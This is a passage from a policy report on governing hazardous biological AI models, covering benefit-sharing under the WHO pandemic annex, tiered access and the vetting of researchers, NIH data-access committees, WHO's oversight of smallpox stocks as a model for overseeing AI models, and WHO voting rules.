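The Cali Fund may apply to pandemic viruses only until the WHO annex takes effect. The decision excludes sequences covered by another international benefit-sharing instrument, unless that instrument provides for using the Fund, so the annex would probably remove the sequences it covers from the Fund's scope. A developer that trained one model on viruses, plants and bacteria could then have duties under both systems. Governments want to avoid such "stacking", but they have not worked out how to divide one model's value between the two systems.

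### Does supplying a sequence earn a share in the model?

Black and colleagues showed in their work on Evo 2 that a small set of viral sequences can improve a model. If a company charges for a model improved this way, the countries that supplied the sequences have a claim on it much like their claim on a vaccine.

James Love of Knowledge Ecology International argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026) that nobody can prove a particular sequence led to a particular drug candidate unless the model has memorised that sequence. He explains that a model does not store its training sequences as separate records. Training on each one adjusts numbers that the model also uses for all the others, and later training changes those numbers again. This difficulty is one of his reasons for tying companies' duties to the sale of products.

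Love is probably right about general models trained on millions of sequences. The records are also poor, since only 16% of the sequences in the three linked public databases include their country of origin, according to Asianet Newsable. Love's argument is weaker for a model that a developer fine-tunes on sequences from one outbreak, because the developer knows which files it added and can compare the model's predictions before and after. An enclave could record both the files and the predictions. The comparison would show whether the outbreak data had improved the model, though not what each sequence contributed to a later drug.

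A general model suits pooled sharing, in which every country gets some access regardless of what it supplied, as with influenza vaccines. A country whose outbreak led to a distinct version of a model has a stronger claim to that version.

Model access could also be useful between pandemics. A paper for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, argues that benefit-sharing must not be confined to pandemic emergencies (Munoz Tellez and Syam, 2026, *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System*). Pledged pandemic vaccines arrive only once there is a pandemic, but scientists could use a model every week and become more skilled with it. They would learn much more by working with the model in an enclave or on their own machines than by receiving its answers from abroad.

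### A poor substitute for doses

A country with no vaccine factory cannot turn a model's prediction into a vaccine. Free access to an AI model would not have brought COVID-19 vaccines any sooner to the Caribbean states that complained of getting them last. The March draft partly deals with this by requiring doses separately from the other options, so a manufacturer could not offer model access instead. But a developer that makes no vaccines could meet its whole non-monetary obligation with model access, and it would choose the option itself. Influenza vaccine makers, given a similar choice, avoided licensing their technology.

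The value of model access is also easy to exaggerate. Suppose a developer charges $50,000 a year for an account and gives 20 accounts to laboratories in poorer countries. It could report a benefit of $1 million, even if the accounts cost it very little and half of them go unused. A better contract would specify the service, including how many people can use it, how long they wait for results and who trains them.

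Access is also insecure, because the host can withdraw it. Governments can block vaccine exports too, but a country keeps the doses it has already received. The March draft requires users to obey national laws on biosecurity and export control, so a developer's government could lawfully stop foreigners from using a model it considered dangerous. It might well do so during an outbreak, when the model would be most useful, because training on the new virus could also make it more hazardous. G2H2 (2026), a Geneva network of civil-society groups, asked negotiators for contracts that would keep researchers in developing countries from having to "surrender their autonomy and authority". A laboratory that came to rely on a model hosted abroad would lose some of its autonomy and authority.

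The hardest problem is that a host can't easily refuse someone who has a right to use the model. In the WHO talks, critics have raised AI mainly as a danger. Down To Earth's *Civil society, scientists raise alarm over safety gaps in WHO pandemic pact* summarises a letter that objects to anonymous access to sequences and warns that AI tools could make harmful pathogens easier to design. Anyone who accepts that warning will want the host to be able to refuse access.

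One solution would be to owe the access to the country rather than to particular scientists. A contract could promise a government ten places in an enclave, and each person it nominated would still have to pass the host's checks. If the host refused someone, the government could nominate somebody else or ask the host's staff to run the analysis. If the host refused everyone, the developer would owe money instead. Without that last provision, a developer could use security as an excuse to avoid its obligations.

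### A country asks for the model

Suppose a country with one good sequencing laboratory and few powerful computers finds a new virus in its hospitals and publishes the first 40 genomes. A foreign company fine-tunes a biological AI model on them, and the new version is better at predicting which changes in the virus might make treatments less effective. The country's health ministry asks the company for the model, and the company could respond with any of the four offers.

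| Offer | Value to the country | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Useful immediately, without new computers or specialists; the host decides which questions to accept | Fairly low, if the host logs requests and withholds hazardous results |
| Supervised use in an enclave | Its scientists can test the model, add unpublished data and gain experience; the host can end their access | Moderate; depends on how well the host checks users and outputs |
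| Computing time | It can build models for its own needs if it has the staff, but does not get this model | Low for most work; serious if someone retrains an open model on hazardous data |
| Weights | It can keep using the model after a dispute, but needs computers and staff to run it | Highest; nobody can recall a copy |

If the model falls into a low-risk category, the company should probably hand over the weights. The security objections would then be weak, and the country would get something it could keep.

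A model that predicts how a human virus could evade treatment is a harder case. In the first weeks, the model's answers would be more useful to this country than its weights, because its laboratory could use them at once to decide which variants to study. The company could then admit a few of the country's scientists to an enclave to check whether the predictions hold for local cases. Computing time would help them train models on their own data, but it would need conditions too. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who follow managed access procedures, and a benefit-sharing contract could require the same procedures.

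Withholding the weights would still leave the country dependent on a foreign company. G2H2 has proposed that only WHO should sublicense the licences that companies give as benefits. Under this proposal, the company would license the model to WHO, which would decide which laboratories could use it, and the weights would stay in the enclave. The company could no longer favour one country's scientists over another's, though the host state could still cut scientists off.

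The ministry's bargaining position is weak because it has already published the genomes. It could withhold later samples or data, but that would slow the response to its own outbreak. A promise of model access, like the influenza contracts, would have to be in place before the virus emerged. It would also need a deadline, since access that comes a year after the outbreak is worth much less to the country than access in the first month.

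## Deciding who is a legitimate researcher when institutions are unequal

A country that had negotiated ten places in an enclave would still need ten scientists who could pass the host's checks. Such checks usually cover whether the applicant is who she claims to be, whether an institution answers for her conduct, whether her project justifies the access, and whether she will work in a secure setting.

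An applicant can do well on some of these and badly on others. Suppose a virologist at a provincial hospital wants to use a hazardous biological AI model to study a local virus. She has a government identity card and a good research plan, but her hospital has no biosafety office or ethics board to vouch for her, and its computers are old and poorly protected. The computers matter only if she wants to keep the weights at the hospital, since an enclave supplies its own computers. The host can infer something about the hospital's budget from the missing offices, but very little about her.

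The four questions carry different weight in existing systems. The BioHub's biosafety checklist mostly covers the setting. For genomic data, *Controlled Access under Review* describes the goal as giving access to "qualified users for a set of approved uses", which leaves open whether being qualified depends on the scientist or her employer.

### What the NTI framework asks of users

The table sets out what Carter and Butchello would require of users at each of their four risk levels.

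| Risk of the tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an interface |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

The host decides whether a user is identifiable and legitimate by checking an email address or phone number and looking for a link to an organisation with an interest in such tools. The user can show this link with an institutional email address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation. If the user needs a reason for access, the host checks identity more strictly, for example by video call or with a government document. The user must also show that she belongs to the scientific community, perhaps through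 publications or conferences. Before providing a full copy of a high-risk model, the host also verifies the project through grant documents, evidence of institutional oversight or a colleague who knows the plans.

It is unclear which column of the table an enclave belongs in. Carter and Butchello mention protected systems that block downloading as a safeguard for sharing full models, which suggests the stricter column. But they relax the rules for interfaces because the host keeps control and can watch what users do, which is also true of an enclave. For a high-risk model, our virologist would have to document a specific project under the stricter column, but only give a good reason under the other.

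At the framework's lower levels, a university mainly needs an email system and a website. At the top level, it needs grants or oversight, or at least a colleague who can be reached by phone. The virologist could probably pass. She might then have trouble using her results, because companies that make synthetic DNA often want a biosafety officer's signature before they fill an order for a sequence resembling a pathogen's.

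Carter and Butchello concede that measures of legitimacy often favour established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They propose flexible criteria, and one of their interviewees wanted a human reviewer rather than automated checks alone. Both changes should help, but the outcome would still depend on what they call "good-faith judgments", and a reviewer will more readily believe an explanation from a university she has heard of.

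The checks also require staff to verify users year after year, which small academic developers may not have. A University of Virginia academic says in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that promotion committees reward scientists for releasing models openly and would mostly not count managed access as a contribution. An international host could take over the checks, which may appeal to developers more than its neutrality.

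### Know Your Scientist and the university as guarantor

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) rely much more on institutions. They argue that nobody can yet reliably predict whether a newly designed protein would be harmful, so a host should look more closely at who is asking. They model this on banks, which verify their customers and watch transactions for signs of money laundering.

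A researcher would apply through her university, which would confirm her identity, evaluate her proposed use and vouch for her. The host would keep a list of institutions it trusts to do this. Once she had access, software would compare her outputs with known pathogens and hazardous functions. A vaccine researcher whose designs resembled influenza proteins could continue after a review, but someone who had claimed to be studying mitochondrial genomes would be questioned more closely about the same designs. The host would also look for suspicious patterns, such as repeated flagged results that do not fit the declared project. A person would have to review the case before the host suspended anyone's access.

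If a university repeatedly vouched for people who misused a model, all its researchers could lose access. Hosts would share lists of banned users and institutions, so that nobody banned from one platform could move to another. These penalties would give universities a strong incentive to be careful about whom they vouch for, and a university knows more about its own staff than a distant host can.

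The plan assumes that a university can vet its researchers, check them against government lists, evaluate risky projects and take responsibility for what happens later. Feldman and colleagues say that institutions already do much of this through hiring, training, and biosafety and ethics reviews. This is true of many American research universities, and they will soon do more. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), a US policy announced in July requires institutions with federal life-science funding to screen all their life-science research, set up a review structure, appoint a responsible official and train researchers every year. A host that treats such structures as signs of trustworthiness will probably find them less often in poorer countries.

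Feldman and colleagues suggest four signs that a researcher is legitimate: a biosafety committee, federally funded research under established oversight, a record of compliance and an existing relationship with the host. A new institute in a poor country might have none of them. The host could require less evidence for less risky models, but the models most useful for studying a dangerous outbreak are likely to be the risky ones.

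An institution could also sponsor an outsider, such as a visiting scholar or an independent researcher. The sponsor would take the blame for any misuse and gain little from good work, so it would have reason to sponsor only people it already knew. Feldman and colleagues also treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a signal of risk. If a busy university turned our virologist down because it had no time to vet her, the next host might see her as more dangerous. Shared ban lists would also spread mistakes, yet the proposal leaves review times and appeals to each host.

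### People who never apply

Even light requirements exclude some people. According to Carter and Butchello, users need an institutional email address to register with GISAID, the pathogen database. A scientist whose hospital gives its staff no email accounts would need an exception to register.

Heavier requirements can stop researchers from applying at all. According to *Genomics and Privacy*, the International Cancer Genome Consortium required authorisation from an ethics board before a researcher could apply. A researcher without access to such a board would never have appeared in the consortium's refusal statistics, so a host that measures fairness by its rejection rate could miss the people its rules affect most.

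### Counting the wrongful decisions

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose 1,010 people apply from well-resourced institutions and 1,010 from poorly resourced ones. Each group includes 1,000 honest applicants and ten impostors who plan to misuse the model.

The host's first rule admits anyone whose institution has a biosafety office and an ethics board. In the well-resourced group, 90% of applicants meet this condition, compared with 30% in the other group. We assume that impostors are as likely to meet it as honest applicants are.

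The host then changes the rule to check each person's identity and project directly, accepting references or past work in place of institutional credentials. Suppose it wrongly rejects 5% of honest applicants from well-resourced institutions and 10% of those from other institutions, who have thinner records. Suppose it also catches six of the ten impostors in the first group and five in the second.

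| Rule | Applicants' institutions | Honest applicants refused | Impostors approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional credentials | Well resourced | 100 | 9 |
| Institutional credentials | Poorly resourced | 700 | 3 |
| Institutional credentials | Total | 800 | 12 |
| Individual review | Well resourced | 50 | 4 |
| Individual review | Poorly resourced | 100 | 5 |
| Individual review | Total | 150 | 9 |

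The credential rule refuses 40% of the impostors and 40% of the honest applicants, so the host would have done as well by drawing lots. The rule looks strict because it keeps out eight impostors, and it seems to work best on the poorer group because only three impostors from that group get in. That number is low only because the rule refuses most people in the group.

Assuming that credentials reveal nothing about intentions is harsh on the credential rule, since a good university might notice that something is wrong. If the well-resourced institutions caught three of their nine impostors, each rule would let in nine in total, but the credential rule would still turn away 650 more honest researchers than the other rule.

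A more serious objection is that individual review may not work well enough. It has to catch at least eight of the 20 impostors to be as safe as the credential rule. If it caught only six, the host would admit two more impostors and 650 more honest scientists than under that rule. That might be acceptable for a medium-risk model inside an enclave, where the host can still stop an impostor after admission. It would be a bad trade if the host were distributing the weights of a high-risk model, because a single impostor could publish them.

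Individual review also costs more. At three hours per application, the host would need 6,060 hours of work, or nearly four full-time reviewers.

### What NIH's committees show

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has faced a similar problem for years in controlling access to human genetic data. According to *Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research*, an official at the applicant's own institution typically reviews a request before an NIH data-access committee does. Approved data go to qualified principal investigators and their institutions, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). A scientist with a good project therefore also needs an employer that can sign for her.

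Learned, Durbin and colleagues (2019) describe this from the applicant's side in *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data*. Their project at the University of California, Santa Cruz, compares tumours from children with thousands of others. Straightforward approvals took two to three months, and complicated ones took up to six. One request for Canadian data took more than six months and needed approval from Canada's finance ministry. NIH's committees were not responsible for all of this time, since the requests went to several repositories and the university also did its own legal reviews. But Santa Cruz at least had lawyers for those reviews and staff to meet the conditions that followed approval, which included yearly renewals and, for one consortium, an up-to-date list of everyone who handled the data.

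Many committees are faster than this. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of 35 members of data-access committees around the world. About 36% said their committee decided in less than a week, and 27% said about a month or more. The most common cause of delay was an incomplete application, but 34% also mentioned verifying the researcher's identity and 23% mentioned verifying the institution's legitimacy. Most members had no formal time set aside for the work. The survey is small, and only three respondents served on committees in Africa or South America, so even the evidence about vetting comes mainly from wealthier regions.

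Bloomfield and colleagues claim that NIH's refusals are hard to contest but cite no evidence. NIH (2025) has since ordered its repositories to adopt standard access procedures, in stages up to February 2026, so older complaints may not describe the current system.

Restrictions on countries are easier to document. From 4 April 2025, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) barred institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access repositories. Applicants there lost access however good their credentials or projects were. An NIH spokesperson quoted in Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* said ongoing projects would end too. University of Marburg's *Researchers from China and five other ‘countries of concern’ barred* (2025) reports that the order closed 21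 databases to these researchers and also halted projects with collaborators in the listed countries.

As NIH worded it, the ban depends on where an institution is located. A French scientist at an institute in Shanghai would lose access, while a Chinese citizen at a university in Boston might keep it. The US government wanted to keep Americans' sensitive personal data from foreign adversaries. A location rule makes some sense for that purpose, because a government can pressure institutions in its territory, but it is a poor way to find people who would misuse a biological AI model.

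An international host could have to apply such a restriction even if its members opposed it. In December 2025, NIH proposed conditions for any controlled-access repository that shares certain human data from NIH-funded research (Federal Register, 2025). The repository would have to review requests in advance, authenticate applicants, meet a security standard and restrict sharing with the listed countries. Registration alone would not count as controlled access. The proposal excludes non-human data, such as virus sequences. But if American funders attached similar terms to hazardous pathogen data, an intergovernmental enclave could accept those data only by excluding institutions in some of its member states.

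### Other ways to establish trust

Small institutions could share the oversight staff and boards they lack. Ten provincial hospitals, for example, might together pay for one biosafety officer and one ethics board. The regional committees that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for reviewing data classifications could also vouch for researchers. However, if the host stopped trusting the regional committee after a serious mistake, all ten hospitals would lose access at once.

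Funders could also vouch for researchers. Carter and Butchello point out that a platform built around a common funder could verify users through their relationship with that funder. CEPI, which is planning a platform, already knows the groups it funds. Scientists without such a funder would still need another way to be verified.

Digital credentials could reduce the repeated work. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, which sets standards for sharing genomic data, has developed Passports, which let a system confirm a researcher's identity and permissions through sources it trusts. If a host accepted them, our virologist would not have to prove her identity again for every model. But if only well-known universities can issue Passports, every host that relies on them will reproduce the existing inequality. Separate credentials for identity, training and project approval, each from a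 different issuer, would serve her better because her hospital's weakness would affect only one of them.

Software could also help judge projects. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* describes a vocabulary that encodes what patients consented to, so a computer can check a request against the permitted uses. This works because a consent form sets the limits beforehand. No equivalent document lists which questions about a virus are too dangerous to ask, so reviewers would probably have to decide many of those cases themselves.

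Sponsorship would be quicker to arrange, but it may fail where scientists most need it. The American policy of July 2026 prohibits some federally funded collaborations involving designated countries, institutions or individuals, and an institution that breaks it could lose eligibility for funding for up to five years. An American university would therefore have good reason to avoid sponsoring anyone the policy might cover.

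Supervised use reduces dependence on institutions the most. Inside an enclave, the host provides the secure setting and sees what each user does, so it can admit people with less proof in advance. It could start the virologist on a lower-risk model and extend her access as she builds a record. But if Feldman and colleagues are right about how badly software predicts biological function, output checks will miss some dangerous designs, so the host would still have to confirm who she is and why she needs a high-risk model.

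Supervision can also make price the barrier instead of credentials. Learned and colleagues had permission to analyse just under 900 tumour samples inside a children's hospital's cloud system, but the first cost estimates were above $50,000. The platform company later agreed to charge less for a pilot. A provincial hospital probably could not have paid the original price or negotiated the discount, so an international enclave would need free or subsidised places.

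None of this protects an applicant from a careless or biased reviewer. To provide that protection, the host would need published criteria, a deadline for each decision and an appeal to someone outside the organisation. Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral arbiter who is neither hostile to scientists nor one of their funders, and an international host should probably exclude its largest donors from this role for the same reason. The host could also publish its refusals by country and type of institution. In the invented example, this data would have shown that the host refused 70% of applicants from poorly resourced institutions and 10% of the others under the credential rule, but it would not have included people who saw the rule and never applied.

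### Refusing a member state's citizen

An international host could refuse a citizen of a member state if its founding agreement gave it that power. Membership lets a government help write the rules, but it need not entitle every citizen to use the models. Few governments would defend an applicant who had lied about her identity, but many would object if the host turned down a qualified scientist because of her nationality.

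The exclusion lists that Feldman and colleagues want hosts to apply are American, including the Treasury's list of sanctioned people and the Commerce Department's Entity List. An intergovernmental host that adopted them would let the US government decide which scientists from other member countries could have access. The UN Security Council's sanctions list would be easier to justify in an international body.

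The hardest refusals would be those based on secret intelligence. If one member warned the host about another member's scientist, the host could not fully explain the refusal to her without exposing the source. One option is to let an independent reviewer with security clearance see the evidence and tell her only whether it supports the refusal. Her government might still suspect a political motive, especially if the warning came from a rival. Accepting a substitute nominee, or having the host's own staff do the analysis, would limit the damage.

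Under a nomination system, a government could keep a critic out by not nominating her. The host should therefore also accept applications directly from scientists, including those whose governments would object.

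## WHO's control of smallpox research: approving work on stocks it does not hold

WHO already decides which research may go ahead on variola virus, which causes smallpox. The disease killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026), before vaccination wiped it out. Only two laboratories are authorised to keep the live virus: the CDC in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state research centre near Novosibirsk. Under WHO's rules, neither may use it in a study without WHO's permission.

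WHO oversees research on smallpox virus stocks that it does not hold. Of the six hosting jobs, it writes the rules, approves the work and checks the laboratories, while the United States and Russia do the rest. The same division of work for biological AI would let a company or national laboratory keep a model's weights on its own computers while an international body approved the riskiest uses. WHO has not proposed this, so the comparison is an inference.

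### How a study gets permission

WHO's authority comes from World Health Assembly resolutions, which let the two laboratories keep the virus on condition that approved research aims at definite results and has a time limit. In 1999 WHO convened an Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research, with members from all its regions, to supervise this research. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* lists four subjects for the committee to oversee: research with live virus, inspections, the sequencing of stored strains, and the distribution of variola DNA to other scientists.

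Suppose scientists at VECTOR want to test a new drug against the live virus. They send WHO a proposal, and the committee considers it at its yearly meeting. The members look at what the study could contribute to public health and whether it needs live variola, since a less dangerous related virus might do. The committee advises WHO's secretariat, which approves the study. The scientists then work in VECTOR's maximum-containment laboratory and report back to the committee.

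The programme is small. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that the committee assessed ten ongoing projects in 2018 and that the secretariat approved them. WHO's *根除天花* (2024), the Chinese text of a report to its Executive Board, reports that the committee assessed 12 new and ongoing proposals in October 2023, but does not state how many the secretariat approved. Neither report mentions a refusal. The laboratories may drop weak ideas before they submit them, but the public record gives little sign of how strict the committee is.

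*Committee on the current state of Research, Development, and Stockpiling of Smallpox* (Lewis, 2023) lists the work planned for 2020 to 2023. The CDC was to sequence 40 stored samples, improve diagnostic tests, and test antibodies and the antiviral drug tecovirimat. It would also measure how well blood samples from vaccine trials neutralised the virus, and assess mice with human immune cells as a model of the disease. VECTOR was to sequence 50 of its remaining 88 samples, test 15 promising compounds, and finish developing a drug and a vaccine, both of which Russia licensed in late 2022.

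WHO's rules let other laboratories study pieces of variola DNA, but none may hold more than 20% of the genome. The rules also prohibit everyone, including the two repositories, from genetically engineering variola or trying to produce live virus from DNA. WHO has not always followed its committee on these points. Miller's *7 recommendations on smallpox* reported that in about 2004 the committee recommended allowing the 20% fragments and also letting the two repositories insert a marker gene into the virus. The current rules allow the fragments but prohibit inserting the gene.

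WHO wants governments to put these recommendations into their own biosafety guidelines or laws. A laboratory in a country that has not done so might go against them without breaking any law.

### What the inspectors can see

Every two years, independent experts inspect each repository for WHO. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* explains that the experts usually visit after the laboratory has shut down and decontaminated for maintenance, so they can enter areas that are hard to access while staff are handling live virus. WHO publishes the experts' reports after removing sensitive details.

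WHO (2018) describes an inspection team's five-day visit to Atlanta in May 2017. The team spent one day inspecting the containment laboratory, its machinery, the virus store and an isolation hospital. The CDC let two members into the long-term storage area. Because of the shutdown, the inspectors saw no practical work, so they chose archived video of one transfer of material and compared it with the written procedures. Two representatives of VECTOR attended as observers but could not join the team's closed discussions.

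The team found nothing that needed immediate correction. It wanted trainers to sign training records consistently and was still waiting for the CDC to supply a document on disinfecting the isolation hospital. It asked for an action plan within 30 days. The report includes a disclaimer that it "places no responsibility on the WHO" and leaves the safety of the virus to the CDC. WHO avoids the liability question that the BioHub faces, but it has to rely on the laboratories to fix what its inspectors find.

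Between visits, WHO depends on what the laboratories tell it. According to the committee's records, quoted in the forum post *One of the CDC's repository freezers for variola virus*, a CDC storage freezer failed in April 2021, and staff kept the samples in another freezer until August and informed WHO in writing. The CDC reported the failure as it should have, but if it hadn't, an outsider would have had trouble finding out.

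Visits have not always come every two years either. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists none at VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023. The list may be incomplete, since the 2017 team mentioned a 2013 inspection that it omits, and the COVID-19 pandemic probably explains much of the gap. An explosion and fire struck VECTOR in September 2019, and if the list is right, WHO's inspectors did not return for another four years. Russia said there was no threat of contamination, the South China Morning Post reported.

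### Inspections after the American withdrawal

In January 2025, a CDC official told staff to stop working with WHO immediately, according to AllSides' *CDC ordered to stop working with WHO immediately* (2025). Outsiders could not tell whether the order covered smallpox. Talk With Rattan's *Trump's W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025) described the two organisations' answers as seemingly contradictory, though a WHO spokesman said the next inspection was due in May 2026.

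A government can leave WHO and still admit its inspectors, as the United States did. WHO inspected the CDC almost on schedule, from 27 April to 1 May, three months after the United States had completed its withdrawal. WHO (2026) reports that the CDC still met international standards and had no problems requiring immediate correction, and asks it for a follow-up plan. WHO had inspected VECTOR the previous November.

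Reciprocity may help explain this. Members of the U.S. Senate warned in a letter that withdrawal raised biosafety risks for Americans, because WHO sets standards for the Russian repository as well as the American one. Each government probably tolerates inspectors partly because it wants them in the other's laboratory.

Other parts of the arrangement look less secure. In late June 2026, WHO's page on the committee listed no report of a meeting after November 2024, although the committee had met every year from 2017 to 2024. Reports can take months to appear, so this does not prove that the meetings stopped. The CDC has also shrunk, and it could store its virus safely but still lack the staff to do the research that justifies keeping it. AJMC (2026) reported in April that the CDC had paused testing for mpox, rabies and more than two dozen other diseases, and that staff cuts of roughly 20 to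 25% might have contributed. The health department called the pause a temporary quality review.

### A temporary permission that keeps being renewed

The two laboratories still hold the virus, although Grant's *WHO punts on smallpox* gives 1993 as the original date for destroying it. The Assembly has discussed destroying it many times since.

| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Destroy the stocks in June 1999, if a later Assembly confirms the date |
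| 1999 | Keep them for research until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | Allow "further, temporary, retention", with no new date |
| 2007 | Confirm retention and order a major review of the research for 2010 |
| 2011 | Reaffirm that the stocks should be destroyed, but set no date |
| 2019 | Consider extending the research by up to five years |
| 2024 | Endorse retention, with another review in 2029 or sooner |

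The 2002 resolution made a new date for destroying the virus depend on research results that would "allow consensus to be reached". This favored countries that wanted to keep the virus, because they could always ask for another result. In 2011, 27 countries backed the American case for more work on vaccines and drugs, while Iran led the opposing side with seven supporters, according to CPHI Online's *WHO Meeting Decides to Delay Smallpox Demolition*.

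Critics believe the research has largely served its purpose. The People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, has repeatedly called for final destruction. It and two other groups argued in *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)* that the number of approved projects should be falling towards zero but was rising. The two counts from 2018 and 2023 are not quite comparable, but they do not show the programme shrinking. Keeping live virus also carries the risk of a laboratory accident.

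The committee's 2018 opinion partly supported the critics. Most members thought that developing safer vaccines required no live virus beyond the studies already approved, and the committee was divided over diagnostic tests. But a majority thought live virus was still needed to develop antiviral drugs, especially one that works differently from tecovirimat.

That argument has held up well. Russia's new drug works in a similar way to tecovirimat, and safety problems will probably limit the use of a third, brincidofovir. Doctors have also seen resistance to tecovirimat in a few mpox patients who needed long treatment. By 2023 the committee considered live virus essential to carry out its recommendations, which again included better vaccines. It cited the global mpox outbreak, declining immunity to smallpox and advances in synthetic biology. These are real changes, and countries did use smallpox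 vaccines and drugs against mpox. Still, it is hard to call the programme time-limited when the committee gives new reasons to continue it each time a goal is met.

Distrust is another obstacle to destruction. During the 2014 debate, The Independent noted that tensions over Ukraine were likely to make each side suspect that the other would secretly keep some of its stock. Witnesses who watch a laboratory destroy its declared vials cannot tell whether it has hidden others.

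Smallpox stocks can go undeclared without anyone hiding them. In 2014, workers at another American facility found 16 old vials labelled as variola or suspected of containing it. Six held live virus, including one previously unknown strain. The CDC took in the vials for testing, and representatives of WHO and the committee later watched their destruction. WHO handled the discovery well, but its list of who held smallpox had been wrong for more than three decades.

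### Horsepox and the limits of guarding a freezer

Scientists then showed that someone might be able to make variola virus without a sample of it. In 2016 the committee learned that researchers had built horsepox virus, a relative of variola, from synthetic DNA, work that a journal published in January 2018. Horsepox does not cause smallpox, but the committee thought the experiment confirmed another WHO advisory group's 2015 conclusion that the risk of smallpox returning had increased.

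The researchers had not taken anything from Atlanta or Novosibirsk, and they apparently did not need WHO's approval, because its permission rules cover variola and not horsepox. Variola's genetic sequence is public, and WHO acknowledges that modern technology makes it possible to create the virus from public information. The ban on creating it therefore works only if governments enforce it and the companies that make DNA refuse suspicious orders.

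In 2023 the committee again recommended that the two laboratories finish sequencing their remaining samples and put the genomes in public databases, and both agreed. Since other variola genomes are already public, the extra ones may add little risk, and they could help scientists design tests. But scientists who are not allowed to hold a quarter of the genome as DNA can download all of it as data.

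Both sides of the debate over destroying the smallpox stocks can cite the horsepox case. Supporters of keeping the stocks can argue that if someone could rebuild the virus, destroying them would not end the danger, and researchers might need live virus to prepare better drugs. Supporters of destruction can argue that if scientists could rebuild the virus in an emergency, there is less reason to keep it. The second argument is weaker than it sounds, because a government that had to recreate smallpox before it could test a drug would lose time and break the ban that WHO wants everyone else to respect.

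WHO's supervision of the stocks still has some value because it makes theft and accidents less likely. Someone who wants the virus has to attempt something much harder than taking it from a freezer.

### Overseeing models that companies hold

An international body could start overseeing biological AI models without building an enclave. It would need expert reviewers and inspectors but no computing centre, and a model's owner might be more willing to admit inspectors than to hand over the weights. The use of observers from the rival laboratory is also worth copying. If two countries each had a hazardous model, specialists from one could join inspections in the other. That would be harder to arrange if most of the hazardous data and models were in the United States, because the United States would have no matching foreign laboratory to inspect in return.

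Smallpox stocks are fairly easy to inspect because variola is held in two known places and a stolen vial leaves a gap in the inventory. Copying model weights leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector could find every file in place a year after the theft. Inspections every two years would be far too infrequent. The overseer would need continuous records of who had opened or moved the weights, stored where the company could not alter them.

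The doubts about destroying smallpox stocks would apply even more strongly to destroying an AI model. Witnesses could watch a company erase the model's weights but could not know whether a copy existed elsewhere.

The CDC and VECTOR are government laboratories, so the Assembly can deal directly with the governments that own them. It has no such relationship with an AI company. A national law could require the company to admit inspectors, or the company could sign a contract with the overseer, as vaccine makers do with WHO. The contract would have to give inspectors a right of entry, list the uses that need approval, and set a deadline for reporting breaches. It would also need penalties, since a company under commercial pressure might ignore a request for an action plan.

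Approval would also have to be quicker. A committee that meets once a year can supervise a dozen slow laboratory projects, but a developer may retrain a model several times between meetings. The body could approve a class of work in advance and reserve individual review for changes that make a model noticeably more capable of harm. Its permissions should expire on a set date unless members vote to extend them, because the smallpox resolutions show how easily a temporary permission becomes permanent.

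Overseeing a model without holding it, like benefit-sharing, works only while something the model depends on is still scarce. Anyone who retrained an open model such as Evo 2 on public viral sequences would be as far outside the overseer's reach as the horsepox researchers were outside WHO's.

An overseer should have authority over a hazard wherever it is, not only at listed sites. In October 2026 a worker at an anti-plague institute in Siberia died, and Russia's health watchdog said there was no risk of an epidemic. *Russia says no epidemic risk as WHO pushes for transparency* (Chernova, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) reports that WHO and the United States were pressing Moscow to be more open. Russia admits WHO's inspectors to VECTOR, but their smallpox mandate does not cover the institute where the worker died. An AI overseer with authority over only two named laboratories would depend just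 as much on a government's goodwill if the dangerous model turned up in a third.

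## Consensus and hostile member states

Russia is a member of WHO, so it has a say in the rules that WHO's smallpox inspectors follow. Members that others distrust could likewise help write the rules of an international host for biological AI. How much damage such a member could do depends largely on how the members make decisions.

Unanimity requires every member to vote in favour. Under consensus, the chair asks whether anyone objects, and the text passes without a vote if no one does. Consensus is easier to reach because a government that dislikes a text can keep quiet, but one formal objection still stops it. Under majority voting, the losing side can't stop the decision, though important decisions often need a qualified majority, usually two-thirds.

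### What WHO's rules allow

WHO's Constitution gives each member one vote, and different decisions need different majorities.

| Decision | Votes needed | Effect on a country that voted no |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty or other agreement | Two-thirds | None, unless the country later accepts it |
| Regulations | More than half | Binding, unless the country rejects them or enters a reservation in time |
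| The budget, or suspending a member's vote | Two-thirds | Applies to every member |
| Most other resolutions | More than half | Usually no legal duty, but the secretariat acts on them |

The two-thirds rule for budgets and suspensions comes from WHO's *Rules of Procedure of the World Health Assembly*, which the Constitution overrides wherever the two conflict. Abstentions do not count, so if 120 countries voted yes or no on a treaty and another 40 abstained, 80 yes votes would be enough to adopt it, although that is only half of the countries present.

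The WHO Constitution limits regulations to five subjects, including quarantine rules and safety standards for biological products in international trade. Rules on who may use an AI model don't clearly fit any of the five, so regulations may not give a host a legal basis, even though they need the fewest votes and bind countries automatically.

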